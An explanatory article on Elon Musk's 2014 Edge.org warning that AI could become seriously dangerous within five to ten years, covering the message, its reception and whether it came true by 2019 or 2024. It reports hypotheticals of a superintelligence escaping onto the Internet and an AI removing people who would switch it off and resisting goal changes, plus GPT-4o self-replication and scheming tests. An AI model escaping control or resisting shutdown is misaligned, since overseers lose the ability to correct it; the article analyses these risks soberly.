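# Elon Musk's 2014 Edge.org warning that AI could turn dangerous within five to ten years

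## What Musk wrote in November 2014 and how it became public

In mid-November 2014, a short message by Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, appeared on Edge.org, John Brockman's website of essays by scientists and technologists. It was among the replies to *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Musk wrote that artificial intelligence (AI) was advancing so fast that "something seriously dangerous" could happen within five years, or "10 years at most". The message soon disappeared from the site, but a reader had taken a screenshot, and news outlets published the text within days. Musk had been warning about AI since the spring, but this time he gave a timeframe, with the five-year limit falling in November 2019 and the ten-year limit in November 2024.

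### The message, claim by claim

The whole text is under 150 words. Musk began with the pace of progress in AI and added in brackets that he was "not referring to narrow AI". Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as filtering spam or playing chess. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-level AI, would handle most of the intellectual tasks a person can. Nobody had built it by 2014. Later in the message, Musk wrote of "digital superintelligences". A superintelligence, which is further off than general AI, would be far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

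Musk added that progress was growing "at a pace close to exponential". A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Something that doubles each year is 32 times as large after five years and 1,024 times as large after ten. Engineers can measure such growth in processor speed or data set size. Nobody could check Musk's claim, because he did not name the quantity he meant and general intelligence had no agreed unit.

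Musk based the claim on his familiarity with AI companies. He wrote that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind", a London AI company that Google had bought that January, had "no idea how fast" AI was advancing. He did not explain how he got from that pace to his dates. He wrote, "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", with ten years as the outer limit. He gave no probability and did not describe the event. He anticipated disbelief and insisted that he was not "crying wolf about something I don't understand".

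In the second paragraph, Musk wrote that he was "not alone" in worrying. He said the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had "taken great steps to ensure safety", but believed they could "shape and control the digital superintelligences" and stop bad ones from "escaping into the Internet". He closed with "That remains to be seen". This was the only place where he hinted at what the danger might look like, a superintelligent system escaping from its makers through the network. He treated containing superintelligences as a problem the companies already faced, although none of them had a general AI to contain.

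### Two versions of the text

The message survives only in copies, which differ. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK*, an early news report, and *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, have a shorter version. The longer version adds a sentence in which Musk described himself as "normally super pro technology" and said that he had never raised the issue "until recent months". That sentence appears in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*, Benson's (2014) report for the news agency UPI, in Dataconomy's *Tesla Motors and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk Expresses Concern* (2014) and, with a word changed, in KitGuru's *Elon Musk thinks that we should be worried about AI technology*. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has the fullest copy, and the only one with "artificial general intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in the opening line.

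Business Insider and *Musk on AGI Timeframes* both have the typo "The" for "They" in the sentence about companies recognising the danger, so they probably come from one source and are hardly independent. The agreement among the longer copies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because SlashGear, Dataconomy and KitGuru all relied on the technology site Mashable. Someone copying a text is more likely to omit a sentence than to invent one, which favours the longer version. But Musk may have made the typo himself, and then the longer version could be a tidied second draft.

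The difference barely affects the prediction, since both versions contain the bracketed remark about narrow AI and the same two dates. The extra sentence does affect Musk's credibility, because he uses it to present himself as a friend of technology who came to the subject late. The timing, at least, is accurate. Emerj, a site about AI in business, compiled a dated list of his statements on AI, and the earliest its writer could find is from April 2014.

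### Who took it down

Business Insider reported that Musk had posted a comment and that it was gone minutes later, but didn't say who had deleted it, a detail other outlets added. *Elon Musk claims robots could kill us all in FIVE YEARS* (2014), a press story that a technology blog reposted, said that Musk deleted the comment himself and cited Business Insider for the suggestion that he feared mockery. The writer seems to have misread Business Insider, whose reporter wrote that Musk, aware that commenters might mock him, defended his views in the text. That remark refers to the "crying wolf" line and doesn't explain the deletion.

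Musk's spokesperson gave a different account to John Paczkowski of the technology site Re/code. According to Bednar's summary on the news site redOrbit, Musk did write the words, but he had emailed them to Brockman and had not intended them for publication. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* gives the same explanation. SlashGear, citing what a spokesperson told Mashable, attributed the publication to a misunderstanding over whether the text was private. Benson reported that Brockman took the message down, but that a visitor to the site had already captured it and posted it on Reddit under the username Buck-Nasty.

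The email account is much better supported. It comes from someone who spoke for Musk, and at least two newsrooms obtained it. It also fits how Edge.org worked. In his introduction to Lanier's essay, Brockman wrote that he was encouraging comments of up to 500 words and hoped to publish them as a "Reality Club conversation", his name for a round of replies by the site's contributors. Replies therefore went through Brockman, and Musk presumably could not post or delete one himself. The mistake is also easy to understand, because Brockman had asked for comments on AI and a short email on the subject arrived from Musk, whom the essay mentions by name and who, according to KitGuru, had contributed to the site before.

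Some doubt remains, because a spokesperson has a motive to describe an awkward text as private and none of these reports quotes Brockman. Nobody established how long the message was up or whether Musk asked for its removal. The confirmation did rule out one theory, suggested by a commenter under *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, that a crank had written to Edge.org in Musk's name.

The spokesperson also said that Musk would write a longer piece on the subject, and on 19 November Dataconomy reported that he meant to publish it soon. He seems never to have done so. Emerj's list, which runs to February 2017, includes no such piece. Its entries after November 2014 are a $10 million donation to AI safety research, signatures on open letters, conference talks, and tweets in which Musk recommended other people's articles. The list is limited evidence, because its compiler calls it incomplete and it omits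 the Edge.org message itself, but a long essay on AI by Musk would have been hard to overlook. Without that essay, the public never learned why he chose five and ten years.

### The essay above the message, and the year's other warnings

News reports of remarks by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had prompted Lanier's essay, which Edge.org published on 14 November. Lanier said that AI programs that recognise faces or translate a memo were useful, and that he had worked on some of them. He objected to the story people tell about such programs, in which computers come alive, surpass their makers and take over, and he likened it to a religion waiting for the end of days. He thought this story was already doing harm. It encouraged overpromising, and the disappointment that follows has repeatedly dried up funding for the field (an "AI winter"). It also hid the people whose work the programs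 rely on. An automatic translator matches phrases against millions of human translations, and companies collect new ones every day without paying for them.

Lanier used a thought experiment to address whether AI might destroy people. He imagined a small assassination drone that anyone could make cheaply on a 3-D printer. In one case, teenagers or terrorists print swarms of them and kill at random. In the other, an AI takes control of the printers and does the same. Because the result is identical, Lanier argued that society should worry about the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, and must find a way to control actuators whoever directs them. He called the focus on autonomous algorithms "a massive misdirection". His argument works well for dangers that depend on a device one can name and restrict, but less well for the fear in Musk's message, since a system cleverer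 than its guards, once loose on the Internet, might find devices that nobody had thought to restrict.

Lanier also made a point about brain research that applies to Musk's dates, although he was not answering Musk's message. He thought it absurd to argue that understanding will soon be complete because it grows exponentially. A traveller who knows only that he is accelerating cannot say when he will arrive, because he does not know how far he has to go. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a goal a thousand times beyond the present level is about ten years away, and a goal a million times beyond it is about twenty. In 2014 nobody knew which of these was closer to the truth, or whether a single scale made sense at all, so Musk could have been right about the pace and still have had no basis for "five years".

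The fear behind Musk's message owed much to *Superintelligence*, a book published that year by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Brockman also mentioned in his introduction. Bostrom asked what happens once machines exceed people in general intelligence. His best-known illustration, which Emerj dates to 2003, is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have no reason to stop at any particular number, and would eventually use the atoms in human bodies as raw material. It could do this without hating people if it were highly capable and its goal took no account of them. On 3 August 2014 Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another tweet he hoped that humanity was not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then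 no longer needed.

Musk made similar remarks on other occasions that year. In June he told CNBC that AI could be dangerous and, when the hosts asked what could be done about it, said he did not know. At a *Vanity Fair* conference in early October he gave his own version of the paperclip story, in which a superintelligence assigned to get rid of spam concludes that the best way is to get rid of humans. He also said that machine intelligence was advancing much faster than almost anyone realised, "even within Silicon Valley", which is close to what he wrote about DeepMind a month later. On 24 October he told a symposium at MIT that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that "we are summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that he also called for international regulation.

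Musk spoke the same way in private, so there is little reason to think that the message was a pose. On 19 November, a few days after it appeared, Mark Zuckerberg had Musk to dinner with two of Facebook's AI researchers, who tried to persuade him that he was wrong. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018).

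### What Musk knew of DeepMind

Whether Musk had good grounds for his warning depends on his acquaintance with DeepMind, which was real. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, describes how Musk met Demis Hassabis, one of the company's founders, in 2012. Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if there were a war or an asteroid strike on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk thought about this in silence for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work.

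Musk also said on CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than for profit, as quoted in *A.I. "is our biggest existential threat"*. Bednar printed this remark directly after a line from the message, as if Musk had written both in November. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher, confirmed the access ten years later with some bitterness. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024) quotes him: "We opened our labs to all these people, especially Elon."

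By November 2014, however, Musk's position had changed. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy DeepMind, he told Hassabis that Google's Larry Page should not control the future of AI, and he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to prevent the sale. They failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014, at a reported price of £400 million. Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk on it, but the council met only once. Isaacson does not date the meeting, so it is unclear how much Musk saw of DeepMind's work between the sale and the message. Musk also had a stake in Vicarious, a San Francisco company that aimed to build a computer that thinks like a person.

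Musk also had a personal interest in the matter. He had just lost DeepMind to Google's Larry Page, who had said in an argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party that machines surpassing people would simply be the next stage of evolution. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* describes a lawsuit a decade later in which Musk traced his alarm about corporate control of powerful AI to Google's move to acquire DeepMind.

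Outsiders could judge DeepMind only by what it had published. In December 2013 its researchers described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games. It was given the screen's pixels and the score but not the rules. As it tried out moves, a neural network (a large set of adjustable numerical connections) estimated how many points each move would eventually bring, and the program used the actual results to correct those estimates. This method is called deep reinforcement learning. The program outplayed a human expert on three of the seven games. In October 2014 DeepMind researchers described the Neural Turing Machine, a neural network with a separate memory that it could write to and read from. It learned simple procedures, such as copying and sorting, from examples. When a reader of *Musk on AGI Timeframes* asked what DeepMind was doing that could justify such alarm, another pointed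 to these two lines of work.

Both were steps towards generality. A chess program plays only chess, whereas DeepMind's learning method worked on different games without any redesign. But the researchers had to train a new network for each game, and a network that had mastered one was of no use for the next. Commenters on the same LessWrong post disagreed about how general the work was. One, who had a technical background in AI, considered it narrow and saw problems that would take far longer than five or ten years to solve. Another thought DeepMind's learners were already general in the range of problems they could learn. Nothing in the published work came close to a general AI, so Musk must have based his dates on something he had seen or heard in private, or else on extrapolation. One commenter guessed that he had been talking to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who expected general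 AI unusually soon, in which case Musk was repeating an expert's opinion.

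## How the press and AI researchers received it

The message set off a burst of news stories and a long thread on LessWrong, whose members had argued about the dangers of AI for years, but few people replied to it directly. Most of what AI researchers wrote about Musk that winter responded to his warnings in general or to Bostrom's book, and some of it was published before the message appeared. No prominent researcher seems to have publicly disputed the five-year and ten-year limits specifically, although several gave their own dates.

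### How robots entered the story

Business Insider headlined its story "Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years". Musk had written of a risk and had not mentioned robots or killing. The headline presented the risk as a certainty and dropped his outer limit of ten years. The article also said he had warned of robots that might decide for themselves to start killing people. His actual words appeared at the bottom of the same page.

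Reporters introduced robots when they retold Musk's earlier remarks. Business Insider described his *Vanity Fair* story about the spam filter as a warning about killer robots, though the lines it quoted don't mention any. Benson wrote that Musk had called "artificial intelligence in robots" the biggest existential threat, but Musk's remark at MIT was about AI itself. UPI's headline was about robots turning on people in the next five years. *Elon Musk claims robots could kill us all in FIVE YEARS* acknowledged that Musk gave no detail, then listed "internet bots" among the dangers he had alluded to, apparently a misreading of his line about superintelligences escaping into the Internet.

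Samin went furthest in *He Thinks Killer Robots Are Coming By 2019*, on the news site Bustle, telling readers that, according to Musk, robots would soon conclude that humans were obsolete, perhaps even harmful to the world, and might decide to exterminate them. She thought global warming deserved more attention.

Some outlets were more careful. Bednar included both of Musk's time limits, writing that the danger could be as little as five years away and that Musk expected a negative event within the decade. IBTimes UK left out robots but warned in its headline of "seriously dangerous" AI in five years. Musk had written of something dangerous happening, which is a different prediction because a dangerous system can exist for years without an accident.

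In a later Q&A on Reddit, a user asked Musk whether talk of machines overtaking people was hype. "The timeframe is not immediate, but we should be concerned," he replied. Business Insider reported his answer under the headline "Robots Aren't Going To Kill Us All ... Just Yet", which mostly corrected its own earlier headline. It is hard to tell whether Musk was retreating, since five years might well count as "not immediate".

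### What LessWrong readers made of the text

The commenters under *Musk on AGI Timeframes* could read the message itself, and they argued about its wording. Some doubted that it was real. One thought "10 years at most" was too overconfident and too clumsy for Musk, and another pointed out that anybody could fake a screenshot. Musk's spokesperson soon confirmed that the message was real, but the first objection suggests that people who took AI risk seriously found the date so implausible that an impostor seemed more likely.

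The commenter with a technical background in AI, who thought the obstacles ahead would take more than five or ten years to overcome, also responded to Musk's fear that an AI could escape onto the Internet. He wrote that the most advanced systems of the day took an input and returned an output, and that nothing in their design would let them do anything else. He did not expect anything from DeepMind to escape any time soon.

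Others asked what would count as "something seriously dangerous". The poster noted that it need not mean a hostile superintelligence, since many disasters were possible between the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes amid automated trading, and an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. One commenter would have counted the prediction as true if narrow AI helped black-market chemists invent drugs faster than regulators could ban them, or if bots eliminated a tenth of all jobs and caused mass unrest. The commenter with the AI background answered that these were ordinary problems of technology, which ordinary policy could handle. Musk's bracketed remark excluding narrow AI supports him if it applies to the whole forecast, but it appears in the sentence about the pace of progress, not the one about the danger.

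The thread also included a reminder that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had once made a similar forecast. He guessed that the "singularity", the point at which machines smarter than people take over technical progress, would come between 2008 and 2015, and most of that period had passed by the time of Musk's warning. Another commenter, who said he was building an AI system, expected better-than-human performance across a wide range of tests by 2018. He thought Musk was roughly right about the timing but considered the danger "pseudo-scientific".

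One reader proposed a bet to test whether Musk meant his warning. The reader would pay Musk $100 immediately, and Musk would pay back an enormous sum if there was still no general AI after ten years. Musk would get his money first because winnings would be useless to him after a catastrophe. Another reader feared that talk of demons and nuclear weapons would give AI the public reputation of genetically modified crops, whose test fields activists had destroyed, and might inspire somebody to violence. A third thought that if Musk believed what he had written, he should give a great deal of money to MIRI and to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

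### Allies who rejected the exponential

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep very capable AI from harming people, shared Musk's worry. On 18 November 2014, within days of his message, it published *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*. The post answers the contributors who had replied to Lanier and does not mention Musk's message, but its first heading contradicts him almost word for word. MIRI said it did not consider AI progress "exponential" or human-level AI likely in about 20 years.

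The physicist Lee Smolin had complained on Edge.org that people who worried about AI offered only a prediction based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom argued that way. Only some kinds of hardware and software had improved exponentially. Chess programs have ratings, so anyone can plot their progress, but most branches of AI had no comparable measure and so no data to plot. This left a very wide range of possible dates. If MIRI was right, neither Musk nor anyone else had a growth rate for AI to report.

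The post then explained why people who thought general AI was a long way off still wanted safety work to start early. MIRI thought the problem was harder than managing climate change and would probably need decades of preparation. Thousands of researchers and officials were working on climate change, but only a handful were working on the safety of advanced AI. The case for urgency therefore rested on how long a solution would take and did not require general AI to arrive soon.

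MIRI's view of the danger was close to Musk's. Where Bostrom used a paperclip maker as his example, MIRI used an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi and which turns everything available into computers. Such an AI would also remove people who might switch it off, and it would resist changes to its goal because it would calculate fewer digits with a different one. MIRI argued that acquiring resources and protecting one's goals are useful for almost any purpose. It answered Lanier's argument about actuators by saying that humans' own actuators are not the reason they rule the planet.

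MIRI returned to the subject in January 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, which names Musk among the people whose public comments had left readers confused. It criticized commentators for hurrying to echo or dismiss his worries without looking at the book he cited. One of the confusions it listed was between how severe a risk is and how soon it will arrive. It argued that learning general AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe general AI were 250 years away. Musk's message had tied severity to nearness in a single sentence, which made the case for safety work seem to depend on his dates.

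### What the most-cited AI scientists expected

MIRI cited a survey of leading AI scientists to show that its own dates were late. For the survey, Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 people answered (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). MIRI's figures come from one of these groups, the 100 most-cited living authors in the field, of whom 29 replied.

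The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing. The median is the middle answer, with half of the respondents giving earlier years and half giving later ones.

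| Chance that the machine exists | Most-cited authors (29 replies), median year | All four groups (170 replies), median year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2075 |

Musk's ten-year limit, November 2024, falls on the first date in the middle column. If he meant that something dangerous would happen by then, the typical respondent strongly disagreed, giving a 90% chance that human-level AI would not even exist. The survey supports him if he meant only that the danger would become a real possibility by then, because a 10% chance of human-level AI within a decade is a large risk to leave unaddressed.

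On these figures, the escaped superintelligence in Musk's second paragraph was much less likely. The same group gave a median 5% chance that a machine far better than people at most professions would follow within two years of the first. Multiplying 10% by 5% gives one chance in 200. The calculation is crude, because medians from separate questions can't strictly be multiplied and an early arrival of the first machine would leave more than two years for the second, but it shows how far Musk's view was from theirs. The scientists still saw some danger, giving on average a 13% chance that the long-run effect of such machines on humanity would be bad and an 8% chance that it would be extremely bad, meaning an existential catastrophe.

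The medians are rough because they rest on 29 replies. People who thought the question silly may also have chosen not to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who belonged to another of the groups, refused to fill in what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom checked whether skeptics had stayed away by personally emailing 17 of the top authors who had not replied and urging them to respond. Two did, and both expected the machine earlier than the median, but two answers are too few to tell. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion and did not offer the results as well-founded predictions. Bostrom thought respondents gave too little probability to dates after 2075 or even 2100.

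### Centuries or hours

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the roboticist Rodney Brooks both replied to Lanier on Edge.org, and both thought the alarm misplaced. Pinker wrote that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, while the wish to dominate comes from the evolution of one kind of primate, so a clever machine need not have it. MIRI accepted this premise but said it missed the point, because its hypothetical pi calculator would be dangerous without any wish to dominate. In his answer to Edge.org's annual question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker also called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and expected engineers to have plenty of chances to correct mistakes along the way. This argument bears on Musk's dates, because engineers would have those chances only if the dangerous system arrived gradually.

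Brooks had made his case before Musk wrote his message. *Some AI items* (2014), a blogger's collection of links, dates his essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* to 10 November. The site Robohub also carried the essay. Brooks thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that recent advances let a machine recognise a cat in a picture, but that this was only one part of intelligence and faster chips would not supply the rest. Aircraft had existed for over a century before engineers made one land on a branch as a bird does. Computing power helped, but the engineers also needed new mathematics.

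Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than laypeople, and forecasters tended to predict it was 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, objected in a comment quoted by MIRI that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody can be confident that it is centuries away. This is a sound objection to Brooks's certainty, and equally to Musk's estimate of "10 years at most".

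Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the best-known AI textbook, wrote the reply most favourable to Musk. He began with the physicist Leo Szilard, who went home in March 1939 convinced that the world was headed for grief after an experiment showed him uranium atoms splitting. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, had dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* gives the same account of these events. Russell wrote that the idea that makes something possible may come hours after an expert calls it impossible, rather than centuries later as Brooks suggested.

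The example shows that an eminent scientist's denial is weak evidence, but it gives less support to a short deadline. Only hours passed between Rutherford's remark and an idea, whereas the first atomic bomb was still almost twelve years away, and a wartime government paid for it. Russell offered no date for AI, and he counted blunt appeals to Moore's law among the unconvincing arguments for alarm. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a summary by a Cambridge research centre that he advised, gives his standard of proof as a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". He also disagreed with Musk about the remedy. Musk had called for regulation in October, while Russell considered limits on basic research misdirected and wanted the field to stop pursuing pure intelligence and instead build intelligence provably aligned with human values.

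### DeepMind's answer on timing

Musk had named DeepMind as the place where outsiders would see how fast AI was moving. Three of the company's founders gave their own view in January 2015, when nearly 200 people answered Edge.org's question about thinking machines (MIRI, 2015). In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) agreed that progress was rapid and that safety deserved serious thought. But they thought some people had become too optimistic, even predicting that human-level AI "might be just around the corner", and they replied, "It's not." They expected the remaining problems to take "a generation of talented researchers" to solve, and welcomed the delay because it left time for questions of safety and ethics.

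Demis Hassabis responded to concerns that Musk and Hawking had raised by saying that people should debate them now, decades before AI had any power worth worrying about, according to the BBC's *Google's Demis Hassabis*. At a news conference, he said such technology was "many, many decades away", as quoted in TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*.

DeepMind, which Google had just bought, had reasons to calm the public, but it also had reasons to sound ambitious because it was competing for researchers. Its founders could also have stayed silent about dates. Their answer weakens Musk's claim to inside knowledge, and especially the guess on LessWrong that he was repeating Shane Legg, because Legg put his name to "a generation" only two months later. Musk may have seen the same work and judged it differently, but then the dates were his own judgement, not DeepMind's.

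### Dinner in Palo Alto, and what Musk did next

The dinner of 19 November, at Zuckerberg's home in Palo Alto, was about Musk's warnings in general, and nothing in Metz's account suggests that anyone brought up the message. The account of what Musk said that evening comes from Yann LeCun, a guest who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail. A few weeks later Musk, still unpersuaded, telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Driving is the kind of narrow task he had excluded from his warning in the message, so the request was not necessarily hypocritical, but it shows that his alarm did not extend to the AI he was selling.

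The wider debate about the dangers of AI continued without Musk's message. In August 2015, *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, drew attention to a rebuttal by Edward Moore Geist of Stanford. Geist thought superintelligence was probably not a real problem, but he agreed with Musk and Bostrom that it was time to take the ethics and policy of AI seriously.

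In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that studies threats to human survival. That year he also helped found OpenAI, an independent laboratory whose explicit goal, according to Metz, was to create superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. A year earlier, Musk had doubted that the leading AI companies could "shape and control" such systems.

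## Whether it came true by 2019 or 2024

Musk's five-year limit passed in November 2019 and his ten-year limit in November 2024. No AI had escaped its makers' control or caused a catastrophe by either date. On the most natural reading of his message, he was wrong both times, but the sentence with the dates can be read in other ways, and on one of them he was partly right.

### What would have counted

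Musk gave no probability and did not define "seriously dangerous". He also warned of a risk rather than predicting an event, so the lack of a disaster by the deadline would not by itself prove him wrong. If an engineer warns that a bridge may collapse within ten years and it doesn't, she may still have been right about the risk, and someone would have to inspect the steel to find out.

There are three reasonable ways to judge whether the prediction came true by 2019 or 2024. On the any-harm reading, it came true if AI of any kind had caused serious harm by then. On the capability reading, it came true if general-purpose AI able to cause serious harm existed by then, even if no disaster had happened. On the loss-of-control reading, it came true only if a general AI had escaped its makers' control and done serious harm by then.

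Musk's wording favours the loss-of-control reading. He set narrow AI aside, wrote of something "happening", and hinted at only one danger, the escape of a superintelligence. This evidence isn't conclusive, because his remark about narrow AI may not apply to the whole forecast, and the word "risk" gives the capability reading some support. The any-harm reading has the least support, since it could count events from before the forecast, such as the flash crash of 2010.

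| Reading | By November 2019 | By November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any-harm | Met, if the bar for "serious" is low | Met |
| Capability | Not met | Partly met: yes for fraud and abusive images, not shown for mass harm |
| Loss-of-control | Not met | Not met |

### November 2019 and the release of GPT-2

GPT-2, one of the most general AI systems of 2019, came from OpenAI, the laboratory Musk had helped to found. It was a language model, a program that continues whatever text a person gives it. According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Those pages happened to contain summaries, translations and answers to questions, so GPT-2 gained some skill at all of these tasks by learning to predict the text. Unlike DeepMind's Atari program, it did not need a new network for each task.

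OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It published a much smaller version first, then larger ones in stages so that it could watch for abuse between releases. In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months but warned that malicious use of the version then available might change that plan. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that the full model came out on 5 November 2019. That was only days before Musk's five-year limit.

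By then, after nine months, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no one doing it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, testing it with four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the full model averaged 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It conceded that it could not know of every threat, so its finding does not prove that nobody had misused the model.

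GPT-2 also had obvious limits. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Even on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage only about half the time. On a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 71%, compared with at least 92% for people.

A later measurement puts GPT-2's practical ability even lower. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks that took from a second to many hours, then gave the tasks to AI models. They calculated each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-2's was two seconds. One of their easiest tasks, choosing which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds.

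On the capability reading, the warning had therefore not come true by 2019. A model that can write propaganda may do harm, but extremists could already write their own, and nobody had shown that GPT-2 made a serious difference. The warning had even more plainly not come true on the loss-of-control reading, because GPT-2 only produced text when someone gave it a prompt, much like the systems the LessWrong commenter had described in 2014.

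If the warning covered any serious harm involving AI, it could be said to have come true by 2019, provided online harassment counts as serious. In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI noted that malicious actors were already using "robotic tools" and fake accounts to smear people and frighten them out of speaking. But people chose the targets and ran the tools, which is very different from a superintelligence escaping human control.

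In February 2019 the digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, though it took no position on whether withholding the model was right. The same complaint applies more strongly to Musk's message, because OpenAI had at least named the misuses it feared and published a technical paper, whereas Musk had asked readers to trust what he had seen in private.

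### What the models of 2024 could do

By 2024, companies were selling AI that could converse on most subjects, write computer programs and make realistic images. Researchers call it general-purpose AI because it performs a wide variety of tasks, though not necessarily as well as a person. These systems don't fit obviously into Musk's division of AI into narrow and general. His remark about narrow AI doesn't clearly exclude them from his warning, but they weren't the general AI he seems to have had in mind.

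Two measures show a large gap between the AI systems of about 2024 and general AI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares models with the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, using the kinds of exercises psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means general AI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, with zero on four of the ten components, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Musk's ten-year limit, 2024, fell between these two models. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which the systems of about 2024 reach only "Emerging AGI", roughly the level of an unskilled person. The next level requires matching the median skilled adult on most tasks.

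A system can be dangerous without being that capable, so the companies' own danger ratings are more relevant to the capability reading. OpenAI rated its models in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy (the ability to act without human help). Under its rules, it would not release a model rated "high" until safeguards had brought the rating down to "medium". OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) rates the model "medium" overall because the highest of the four ratings counts. GPT-4o only just reached "medium" for persuasion and rated "low" in the other three categories. Its political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive on the whole than professional writers' articles, but did better in three of twelve comparisons.

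The autonomy tests bear most directly on Musk's fear of escape. OpenAI's staff gave GPT-4o tasks that an AI would need to master to copy itself elsewhere and acquire resources, such as setting up a language model on rented cloud computers. It completed none of the replication tasks in 100 trials. It could log in to a remote machine, but then often spent a long time trying to fix its own simple mistakes. Automatic marking counted a few runs as successes, but staff who checked them found that the model had, for example, started a web server without connecting it to a language model. GPT-4o also did badly at hacking. With ten attempts at each problem, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level.

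OpenAI set these thresholds itself and had a product to sell, which is a reason for caution. But it let two outside groups test the model. METR, which measures how well AI works on its own, found no significant improvement over GPT-4 on tasks related to autonomy. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model might deceive its overseers, thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

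The strongest evidence for Musk in 2024 concerns biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by 96 experts, one major AI company raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". In tests, a general-purpose system sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access did. But making such a weapon would still have required substantial expertise and resources. AI had also become more useful to hackers. Researchers had built systems that found and exploited some software weaknesses on their own, and one that, with human help, found a previously unknown weakness in widely used software.

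Whether the capability reading was met by November 2024 depends on what counts as serious harm. General-purpose AI could already help criminals commit fraud by imitating voices, and they were using it to produce sexual images of children. If that is enough, the reading was met. If "seriously dangerous" means dangerous to large numbers of people, which fits better with Musk's earlier comparison of AI to nuclear weapons, the 2024 evidence shows warning signs but no proven ability to cause harm on that scale.

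### Harm, but no escape

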